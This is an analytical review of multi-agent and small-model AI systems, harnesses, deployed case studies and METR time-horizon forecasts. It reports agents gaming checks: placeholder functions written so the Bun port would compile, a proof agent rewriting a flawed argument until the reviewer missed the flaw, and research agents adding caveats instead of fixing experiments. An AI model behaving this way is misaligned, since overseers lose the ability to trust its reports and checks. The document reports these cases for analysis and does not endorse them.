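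In Meyerson and colleagues' experiment, errors were nearly independent. They ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on a sample of 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 rounds of calls for no apparent reason. Without the filter on long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

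These are repetitive moves in a puzzle with a complete set of rules. In less uniform work, a model may misread an ambiguous clause the same way across a whole group of calls, or repeat the same false belief from training. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each call or using different models, though mixing two small models barely improved the vote in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's trial. An outside check, such as running a program's tests, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's beliefs.

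### A small router with a growing team

A small model might also direct other agents instead of doing the work itself. *MonoScale* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, as the router. The router splits a question into parts, assigns each part to an agent and puts the results into the final format. The agents have different tools, such as web search, mathematics software or image analysis.

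Adding agents to a system that routes tasks among them can make it worse, because the router has only a description of each new agent. MonoScale therefore tests each new agent. It generates about 50 tasks suited to the agent, and the router tries four plans on each. A language model then turns the successes and failures into written rules about when to use the agent. A rule can also ban an agent that does more harm than good. The router uses these rules in later tasks, and its weights stay fixed. Testing costs about $19.50 per agent.

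The table shows results on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching, reading files and planning.

| Router | 3 agents | 10 agents, no rules | 10 agents, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 44.8% | 42.4% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1% | not reported | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.6% | 57.6% | not reported |

With ten agents, the rules raised the small router's score by almost 13 points. The rules about when not to use an agent mattered most, and without them the score was 40.0%.

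The small router also beat GPT-5, by one question out of 165, but it had seven more agents. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the small router scored 19.88% with ten agents, and GPT-5 scored 19.63% with three. That is a lead of one question in 400, and GPT-5 again lacked the extra agents and the rules.

Shao, Liu and colleagues defend the comparison on practical grounds. A strong router without rules sometimes gets worse as its team grows, so a developer can't know in advance which team size will suit it. That is a fair reason to want the rules, but it doesn't justify withholding them from the large model. Their test with Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, is closer to a fair comparison. With its own rules and the same ten agents, Gemini 3 Flash beat Qwen3-30B by 7 points. Even without rules, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the small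 router did with them.

A small router can also direct agents that rely on large models. One agent in the pool has a tool that sends hard questions to what the paper calls "a more powerful model". That agent is eighth in the paper's list. If the agents joined in that order, the router, Qwen3-30B, had already risen from 11.7% to 18.7% on the exam before the eighth agent joined. The router scored higher than GPT-5 only afterward, and it reached 23.4% after the researchers added ten more agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. MonoScale is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn to delegate, but not that a system of small models matches a large one.

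The experiments also included a team in which four of the ten agents were faulty. One was advertised as an elite programmer but could not run code. Gemini 3 Pro's performance dropped sharply as these agents joined, while the small router with rules stayed steady, improving slightly. Experience with each agent may therefore matter more than the router's general ability in an open market of agents, where descriptions may be wrong or dishonest.

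### Small models in the ARC-AGI-3 competition

ARC Prize's competition on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, tests small models more directly. Teams submit their systems through Kaggle, a website for programming contests. The systems run offline, so they can't call a commercial model, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the limits on their computation as strict.

ARC Prize (2026) describes the three winners of the first milestone prize, for which entries closed on June 30:

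- The Duck, by Tufa Labs, came first. It uses Qwen 3.6 27B, with 27 billion parameters, which plays by writing and running Python. When the context window fills up, the software drops the oldest messages.
- Reki came second with Gemma-4-31B, which has 31 billion parameters. The model looks at pictures of the board and chooses up to four actions at a time. It also keeps notes on what it has learned, and hand-written rules suggest where to click.
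- Forge, by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, came third with the same model and a similar design. It can also generate several possible actions and have an arbiter choose among them.

All three systems are harnesses around a small model, but the more elaborate parts didn't help much. Tufa Labs found that its model played worse with hand-made tools, and attributed its gains to using images and better base models. Forge had its best run with all its extra machinery switched off. These are the teams' own reports about single entries, not controlled experiments, but they agree with Rodionov's finding that simple coding agents do nearly as well as elaborate ones.

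ARC Prize's announcement gives the ranking without any scores, so it doesn't show how close these entries came to frontier models. The second milestone closed on September 30, and ARC Prize plans to announce the final results on December 4.

Frontier models were doing badly when the first milestone closed. Alberto's July newsletter, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives official scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. A small model with a modest score could have matched most of these. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the Standard harness, so a score that matched the frontier in June would now be far behind.

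The budgets also differ enormously. Astra's run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, roughly $475 per game. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the previous year's best Kaggle entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of grid puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on that benchmark by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, though official tests of commercial models use a different set of puzzles. A small system that loses under a strict spending limit might do better with more computation, so the contest measures efficiency as much as ability.

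The coding-agent runs that Wu and colleagues traced are a better comparison, because the models had similar harnesses. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model cleared less than a quarter of the public levels, while Opus 5 cleared nearly all. Training aimed at such games may explain some of this gap. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and that the model improved much less on a private set of puzzle games. Even so, having files, code and a complete log fell far short of compensating for the weaker model.

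### What small models learn from large ones

A small model that matches a large one may still have got its skill from a large model. Belcak and colleagues cite the models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in DeepSeek's R1-Distill series, and report that the 7-billion-parameter version outperforms GPT-4o. DeepSeek made these models by distillation, training them on text generated by R1, its much larger reasoning model. Their performance is evidence that a few billion parameters can be enough to match a large model, but not that anyone could have produced such models without R1.

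Their procedure for replacing large models depends on large models in the same way. A developer runs the agent with a large model and records the agent's requests and the model's answers. After removing private data, the developer groups the records into recurring tasks and trains a small model on each, typically with 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Sometimes the small model learns directly to imitate the large model's answers.

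Several of the small models in earlier experiments had similar help, including the verifiers in T1, the Qwen3-8B root for Recursive Language Models, and the Qwen3.5-9B model that imitated GLM.

A small model can still save money when it depends on a large model for its training examples. Suppose the large model answers 100,000 requests to create those examples, and a small model that costs a twentieth as much per request then handles 10 million requests for the same task without the large model's help. Leaving aside the cost of training, the total equals the price of 600,000 large-model calls, or 6% of the cost of using the large model for all 10 million.

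A teacher isn't always necessary either. GPT-J learned to use Toolformer's tools from its own attempts, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works similarly. But it needs some early successes to build on, and Qwen3.5-9B soon stopped improving when it had only its own games to learn from.

The dependence matters most for work that nobody has done before. No logs exist of a large model doing such work, and a developer can't define its recurring tasks in advance. If small models learn new skills mainly by copying larger models, they can make a skill cheaper to use and more widespread only after a larger model has learned it.

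## What deployed systems show

Companies already use composed systems for paid work, on problems that nobody designed as tests and with far larger budgets than most experiments. Their accounts show what goes wrong over days of work, how people correct it and what it costs. These accounts are much less useful for finding causes, because companies seldom repeat a job without the harness and they choose which jobs to write about. Most of the figures also come from the people who built the system, some of whom work for the company that sells the underlying model.

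### Anthropic's research system

Claude's Research feature answers questions that need many searches of the web or of a company's files. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), published on 13 June 2025, describes how it works:

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, because the software cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates several search agents, typically three to five. Each gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover.
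3. The search agents work at the same time, each in its own context window, and send back condensed findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings, then either creates more search agents or stops.
5. Another agent goes through the finished report and matches its claims to sources.

Early versions of Anthropic's research system divided the work badly. Some created 50 search agents for a simple question. When the lead agent's instruction was only to research the semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic added rules to the prompts, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and more than ten agents only for complex research. Running agents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

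The system, which used Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4 for the searchers, scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. This gain is relative, and Anthropic gives neither score. If the maximum was 100%, the single agent can't have scored above about 53%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The system divided the companies among its agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

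The team also used far more computation than the single agent. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

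Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. That is plausible, but the 80% figure comes from a different test than the 90.2% gain and doesn't show how well one agent would have done with four times the tokens. One agent might not have been able to use that many, because its context window would have filled up. The model also mattered, since moving from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

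### Cognition's case for undivided context

A day earlier, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had published the opposite advice in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). The post's example is a team of agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One agent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that moves the wrong way. Giving both agents the original request prevents some of these misunderstandings. But the bird and the background may still clash in style, because neither agent can see what the other is doing.

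Yan argued that every action includes decisions that nobody wrote down, and that these produce bad results when they conflict. He recommended a single agent that keeps the whole history in its context, with a separate model to compress that history on very long jobs. His argument resembles Ngo's objection to Drexler, that the understanding behind a complex task is hard to hand over.

Yan also said that many coding tools in 2024, including Devin, used a large model to explain an edit in words and a small model to rewrite the file. The small model often misread explanations that were even slightly ambiguous. By mid-2025, a single model more often did both jobs.

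The companies disagreed less than their advice suggests. Anthropic also considered most coding a poor fit for multi-agent systems, because less of it can run in parallel and the parts depend on one another. Two agents editing the same program can easily undo each other's work, which isn't a risk when they only read the same web page.

Cognition has since changed its position somewhat. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still advises against having several agents write code in parallel, but reports success when one agent writes and others review or advise. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it starts without Devin's context, an exception to the earlier advice to share everything. Yan doesn't compare the review agent with a single agent that uses the same number of tokens to check its own work.

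A manager agent can now also divide a large job among several copies of Devin, although making this coherent took a lot of work. Yan considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". That is one company's judgment, but the company has a commercial reason to make such networks work, so its view counts against the patchwork hypothesis as a description of current practice.

### Porting Bun to Rust

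Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, goes further than Yan recommends and can now run workflows in which dozens of agents write and review code at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using about 50 of these workflows to translate Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025.

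The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. A workflow then worked out how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory, and recorded this in a second file.
2. The agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
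3. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults in it. A fourth applied the corrections.
4. Similar loops fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through the failures in Bun's test suite.

Up to 64 agents worked at once. About two minutes into the full translation, some ran version-control commands that disturbed the others' unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Sumner, the "one supervising engineer", knew the program thoroughly and monitored the workflows closely for most of the 11 days.

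After 11 days, the new version passed the whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks, on all six platforms. Sumner reports that the agents skipped or deleted no tests. The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked and then broke), all since fixed. Some outside evidence also suggests that the new version is in use. Willison (2026) found that the copy of Claude Code on his own computer contained a version of Bun newer than the latest official release, as Sumner's account implied.

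The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The agents read about 113 tokens for every token they wrote, and 92% of what they read was cached, which lowered the price.

The port had features that most programming lacks, which weakens it as a counterexample to Yan's advice. The guide settled many decisions in advance, the original program specified what each file had to do, and the tests could check the result. Yan says other large demonstrations also have a simple, verifiable criterion for success. MAKER's million-step puzzle had clear steps and dependable checks too, but Bun's port produced software that people use.

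The account can't show how much of the success came from the workflows. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and began the project to see what the new model could do. He also says that without Claude Code's workflows he would have had to write his own harness. Separating the model's contribution from that of the workflows would require running an older model in the same workflows, or the new model alone in a simple loop.

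### Google's AI co-mathematician

Google's AI co-mathematician has been compared more directly with its base model. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a harness for commercially available models, with no special training. A mathematician agrees on a question and goals with a coordinating agent, which starts a separate line of work for each goal. Each line has its own coordinator, which can call on agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. The agents share files and exchange messages, reviewers check their reports, and the system records failed approaches.

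Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the system on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects. Epoch entered the problems itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), including three that no earlier system had solved. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%.

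The 29-percentage-point increase is good evidence for the harness claim, but the two setups differed in more than design. Epoch's usual harness gives a model a Python interpreter and a strict token limit, whereas the co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on tokens or model calls. Its proof agent could also use Gemini Deep Think, Google's system for longer reasoning. The paper has no equal-compute test to show how much of the gain would remain.

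In examples from an internal test, some of the help came from specific tools. For a problem about tilings, the system converted the main question into a form that standard software could solve, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think tried a much harder, purely theoretical solution. On another problem, it looked up the exact conditions of published theorems, while the other two tried to work without them.

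The system's reviewers were useful but sometimes made matters worse. An agent that couldn't repair a flawed argument might keep rewriting it until the reviewer no longer noticed the flaw. At other times the two never agreed, and the argument made steadily less sense as the agent revised it. Zheng and colleagues also found that the system was far worse than a human at deciding what to do next when it ran into an unplanned difficulty.

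### Engineering without research judgment

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied that kind of judgment directly. Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who had written it then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

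Claude Opus 4.8 ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. It had a computer, web access, rented AI chips, a research log, and the ability to create other agents. It handled all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

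The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small and badly designed tests. On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work, which the human reviewer called "a huge leap".

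More computation would probably not have helped these projects, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. More review might not have helped either. A reviewing agent raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to change the experiments. The reviewing agent never recommended accepting any of the many drafts it read, but it was not given any good papers, so it may simply reject everything.

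Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. People also intervened three times, to fix a bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. A better harness or a newer model might do better, but Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex.

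In the Bun port, a failed test showed an agent that its code was wrong, and the original program showed what to aim for. In the research projects, the agents had to decide for themselves which evidence would settle the question and when to start again. They had tools, a log, reviewers and spare money, so most of what they lacked would have had to come from the model rather than from the system around it. Drexler's argument depends on services taking over AI research, and these agents failed at the harder part of that work.

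### What coding agents look like inside

Published successes tend to involve elaborate systems, so it helps to examine the tools that programmers commonly use. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and recorded how each selects its next action.

| Main way of controlling the work | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| The model picks an action, sees the result and repeats | 7 |
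| The work passes through set phases with different tools | 2 |
| The agent explores a tree of alternative actions | 2 |
| A fixed sequence of steps, with no feedback between stages | 1 |
| The user starts each round of edits | 1 |

These categories simplify the designs, because 11 of the 13 agents combine several methods, such as a simple loop with repeated testing. But the five agents with the most stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, all use the simple loop as their main structure. The two that explore trees have the fewest stars, and their developers built both mainly for a benchmark.

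The agents differ more in how they manage a full context window. Rombaut found seven strategies. Several agents have a model write a summary when the text reaches a certain length. Google's Gemini CLI then has the model check whether the summary has lost anything important. Cline lets the model decide when to summarise. Others keep the window from filling by clearing messages between stages or limiting the number of searches. One deliberately minimal agent does nothing and crashes when the window is full.

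Agents often use simple storage outside the context window. Codex keeps a log and a database that let a user resume an earlier session, and Aider can read files that describe a project's conventions. Eight of the agents let the model search code with ordinary keyword commands, and only one gives it a search tool based on embeddings. Keyword search suits code because a function has the same name wherever it appears, so this preference may not extend to other kinds of document.

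Rombaut did not compare the agents' performance, so the sample shows which designs people have built but not which work best. It also leaves out Claude Code and other commercial agents whose code he couldn't inspect.

### Which models do the work

Ten of the 13 coding agents use more than one model, mainly to save money. Aider uses what it calls a weak model to write summaries and short descriptions of code changes. Prometheus uses its stronger model to analyse problems, edit code and choose between solutions, and a cheaper one for mechanical steps such as running tests. This is close to what Belcak and colleagues recommend, which is to keep a large model for difficult tasks. However, a cheaper model may still be far too large to run on a single machine.

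The systems in the case studies rely on frontier models for the hardest work. In Anthropic's research system, mid-sized Sonnet 4 agents did the searching, but a larger model, Opus 4, planned their work and combined the results. The co-mathematician used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think, and the Bun port used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. Kirgis and colleagues chose Opus 4.8 because it did best in trial runs.

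Cognition tried reversing these roles. Its cheaper and faster model, SWE-1.5, did the work and could call Sonnet 4.5 for help. This saved money but closed only a small part of the performance gap. SWE-1.5 often called Sonnet 4.5 at the wrong times or with the wrong questions, so its own ability limited the results. A later version, SWE-1.6, did better but still fell short of Cognition's standard. Pairing Claude with OpenAI's GPT models worked well, because each could handle the parts it was better at. Yan expects training to fix the problem with weaker lead models, and reports that Anthropic has tested a similar feature. For now, Cognition's experience is evidence against the small-model claim in the form that matters most for cost, where a weak model leads and gets occasional help.

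Customers also seem to have moved from mid-sized models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet class, to large ones, such as its Opus class. Yan says the most popular choices shifted over a few months because the large models perform better, but he gives no figures. He is also describing software development, where a mistake can cost much more than a smaller model saves. The same post predicts that frontier models will become too expensive for most everyday tasks, which would push developers back toward mixed systems.

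Usage figures would also need careful reading, because one model can handle most of the calls while another accounts for most of the spending. Suppose a small model handles 80% of a system's calls and a large model handles the rest at 20 times the price per call. The large model then accounts for 83% of the bill. Neither figure shows whether the system could work without the large model.

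## Estimates of what the surrounding system contributes and what long projects need

Companies rarely run the same job with and without a harness, so researchers have tried to estimate a harness's contribution from published test results. One method converts each improvement into the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect. Forecasters have used such estimates, along with measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, to predict when AI will handle projects that last weeks.

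### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call their unit compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the tool, prompt or harness.
2. Measure the score of the same model with it.
3. Estimate the training computation C′ that a model without the addition would need to reach the higher score.
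4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the addition helps as much on that test as five times the training.

Davidson and colleagues use Toolformer as one of their examples. Its base model, GPT-J, took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations to train, while GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23, roughly 20 times as many. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. On question answering, Toolformer beat only a model with 7 times its training computation, and on translation it showed no significant improvement.

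Toolformer's arithmetic scores also show how the method can mislead. With tool calls disabled, Toolformer still scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on school word problems, so the same calculation would attribute a gain of more than 20 to a calculator it wasn't using. Davidson and colleagues warn that the estimate is less reliable because GPT-J and GPT-3 belong to different model families.

The table shows some of their other estimates.

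| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval added to an existing model (RETRO) | 8 to 43 on two sets of text, almost none on two others | less than 1.1 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | about 9 or more on several tests | about 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches a tree of attempts | more than 10 on a programming test | about 80 times |
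| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on maths problems | about 200 times |

Most of the additions Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Teaching a model to use one typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training. These figures date from the era of GPT-3 and the first GPT-4, and some are probably too high. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to publish the tests that suit their method. RETRO's gain of 43 was measured on Wikipedia text, where leaked copies inflated its results.

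Extrapolation can produce even larger estimates. On the HotpotQA question set, LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent, while GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with an estimated ten times the training computation. If every tenfold increase in training computation adds 15 points, the gain from LATS is equivalent to increasing it by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If a tenfold increase adds 20 points instead, the factor is only about 90. Davidson and colleagues call their own figure very uncertain. They also expect diminishing returns when several additions help with the same task, so multiplying the separate gains would be wrong.

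### Abilities that more training can't supply

The third step fails when no amount of training would raise the score, as when a question requires today's share prices or a company's private files. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many agents and suggest comparing one agent design with another. A similar problem arises on tests where extra training helps little. Even a tool that helps only slightly then appears to produce an enormous gain, because the larger model did badly.

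Some multi-step computations may also be hard to train into a model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model that can perform every step in a harness may still be unable to represent the whole computation by itself. In the experiments, a model trained to reproduce the harness's work still fell short of the harness, and more data, other formats and longer training didn't close the gap. A larger model might close it, so a compute-equivalent gain could still exist. But the result is an exception to the pattern of developers training a harness's methods into the next model.

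### Newer measurements

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined the sources of the gain from automatically improved harnesses. Much of it came from overfitting to the development tasks or from using more computation per answer. On the CREATE benchmark, a plain baseline with equal computation recovered 49% of the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5. For a Qwen model, the baseline outperformed the improved harness. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, more of the gain carried over to new tasks.

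A harness may also add less to newer models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesises that training models as coding agents has replaced much of what harnesses used to do, such as recovering from a failed step or deciding when to stop. Where a specialised harness had outperformed a basic one with a weaker model, the basic harness tended to catch up when paired with a stronger model. Rodionov's results on ARC-AGI-3 followed the same pattern. The estimates from 2023 may therefore overstate what the same methods would add today.

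*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses several thousand test results to estimate the best accuracy that developers can reach from a given amount of initial training. This estimate could improve the third step of the calculation, but it wouldn't isolate the harness's contribution, because the tested models had already been through current post-training (the further training that follows the initial run). In an Alignment Forum post, Eli and Joel began to forecast future compute-equivalent gains and said that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork.

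### "Unhobbling"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, included gains of this kind in a well-known 2024 forecast, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted progress by adding up powers of ten. He expected larger computers and better algorithms together to have the same effect as increasing training computation about 100,000 times between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which means removing obvious limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has.

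He left unhobbling out of the total because it was hard to quantify, but thought its past effect was roughly as large as that of bigger computers. He cited the 2023 survey as finding typical gains of 5 to 30 times. He also cited tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which systems built on the same GPT-4 base model rose from 5% to nearly 40%.

This evidence is only partly about harnesses. Post-training raised GPT-4 from 5% to 20% on METR's tests, and a mixture of further post-training, tools and scaffolding produced the rest of the gain. Aschenbrenner's list of unhobbling methods also includes training on human feedback and longer context windows, both of which change the model. His forecast therefore supports the view that much capability is added after a model's initial training, but it doesn't show how much comes from composition.

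He said a chatbot would become something like a remote worker if it had enough context about the employer, could think for much longer, and could use a computer. He based his estimate of the benefit of longer thinking on a result from the board game Hex, in which about 16 times more computation during play helped as much as 10 times more training. If language models followed the same rule, 10,000 times more thinking would help as much as very roughly 1,000 times more training. However, a board game has a clear winner, and extra thinking helps less when nobody can tell which line of thought was right.

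### What METR's task horizon measures

Recent forecasts rely less on compute-equivalent gain than on METR's time horizon. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures. With t for the human time, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks. METR computes both values from the same two-parameter curve, so, as METR (2026) notes in a discussion of the method's limits, the 80% horizon isn't fully independent evidence.

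*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of the tasks are that long. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. In a January 2026 update, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

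METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several limits on what these numbers mean:

- The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.
- The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier work and when people judge the whole result.
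- The human times come from people new to the project. An experienced employee would often need less time for the same work.
- A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, because many workers could share them.

The last rule excludes work that splits easily among agents, which is where teams did best in equal-compute tests. A horizon can still reflect the benefit of tools and notes, but it provides little evidence about the value of a large team.

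Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks of 2 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the shorter tasks may therefore be too steep.

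METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

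### Simple and elaborate harnesses on METR's tasks

METR always tests a model inside a harness, so its time horizons measure the combined performance of the two. METR (2026) compared its usual harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, with the companies' own coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to see how much the choice of harness matters. ReAct, the simplest of METR's harnesses, is a plain loop. Triframe prompts a model for advice before each action, generates several candidate actions and uses other model calls to rate them. Claude Code and Codex have much longer instructions, and their developers have tuned them for their own models.

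METR repeatedly resampled its results to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also wondered whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising the limit for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed the preliminary result.

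These comparisons show that once a harness provides the basics, more elaborate designs may add little on this kind of task. They don't show that harnesses are unimportant, because all four harnesses give the model tools and a loop, whereas the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 removed the model's earlier reasoning. METR also notes that people normally guide Claude Code and Codex during a task, while its tests allow no human help.

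Results were more mixed in *PostTrainBench* (2026), which had agents train small models to perform better. Most of the commercial models tested in two harnesses scored higher in their developer's own. The exception was Opus 4.5, which scored 17.1% in Claude Code and 17.3% in the open-source OpenCode. The right token limit also depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that raising the limit improved scores a lot on some benchmarks and only a little on others. Newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks, and doing so more reliably, rather than by using fewer tokens.

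### What current forecasts assume

Cotra, who works at METR, predicts the measured horizon without separate estimates for models and harnesses. In January 2026 she expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered this much too low. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast that puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, attributes that speed to training and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. Such forecasts include harness improvements only if they affect METR's results, so they would miss a new memory system that METR didn't use.

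A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If the trend continues, that would take ten months at 89 days per doubling, or nearly fourteen at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. Counting from May 2026, agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks between March and July 2027.

Measurements of real work suggest a later date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. If the 50% horizon for this work is about 3 hours, reaching month-long tasks would take 5.8 more doublings, or almost two years at four months each. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap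 between benchmarks and real work is widening, which would make even that estimate too early.

### A project that lasts a month

A month-long project can mean a month of human work or a month of an agent's running time. Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week, which comes to about 1 million tokens a month. That would fit in one of Claude's largest context windows. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, an agent running nonstop for 30 days would produce about 130 million tokens, enough to fill 130 windows. METR allowed its agents 8 to 32 million tokens for tasks that mostly take people hours, which suggests that 1 million is too low for an agent that also reads files and retries failed steps.

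In the longer case, the agent fills a window about every five and a half hours, and the harness then has to compact it. Suppose each compaction independently has a 99% chance of keeping a given fact, and the agent hasn't stored the fact anywhere else. The probability that the fact survives 130 compactions is 0.99^130, or 27%. With a 200,000-token window, it would have to survive 648 compactions, and the probability would fall to about 0.15%. For a 95% chance of survival with the larger window, each compaction would have to keep the fact 99.96% of the time.

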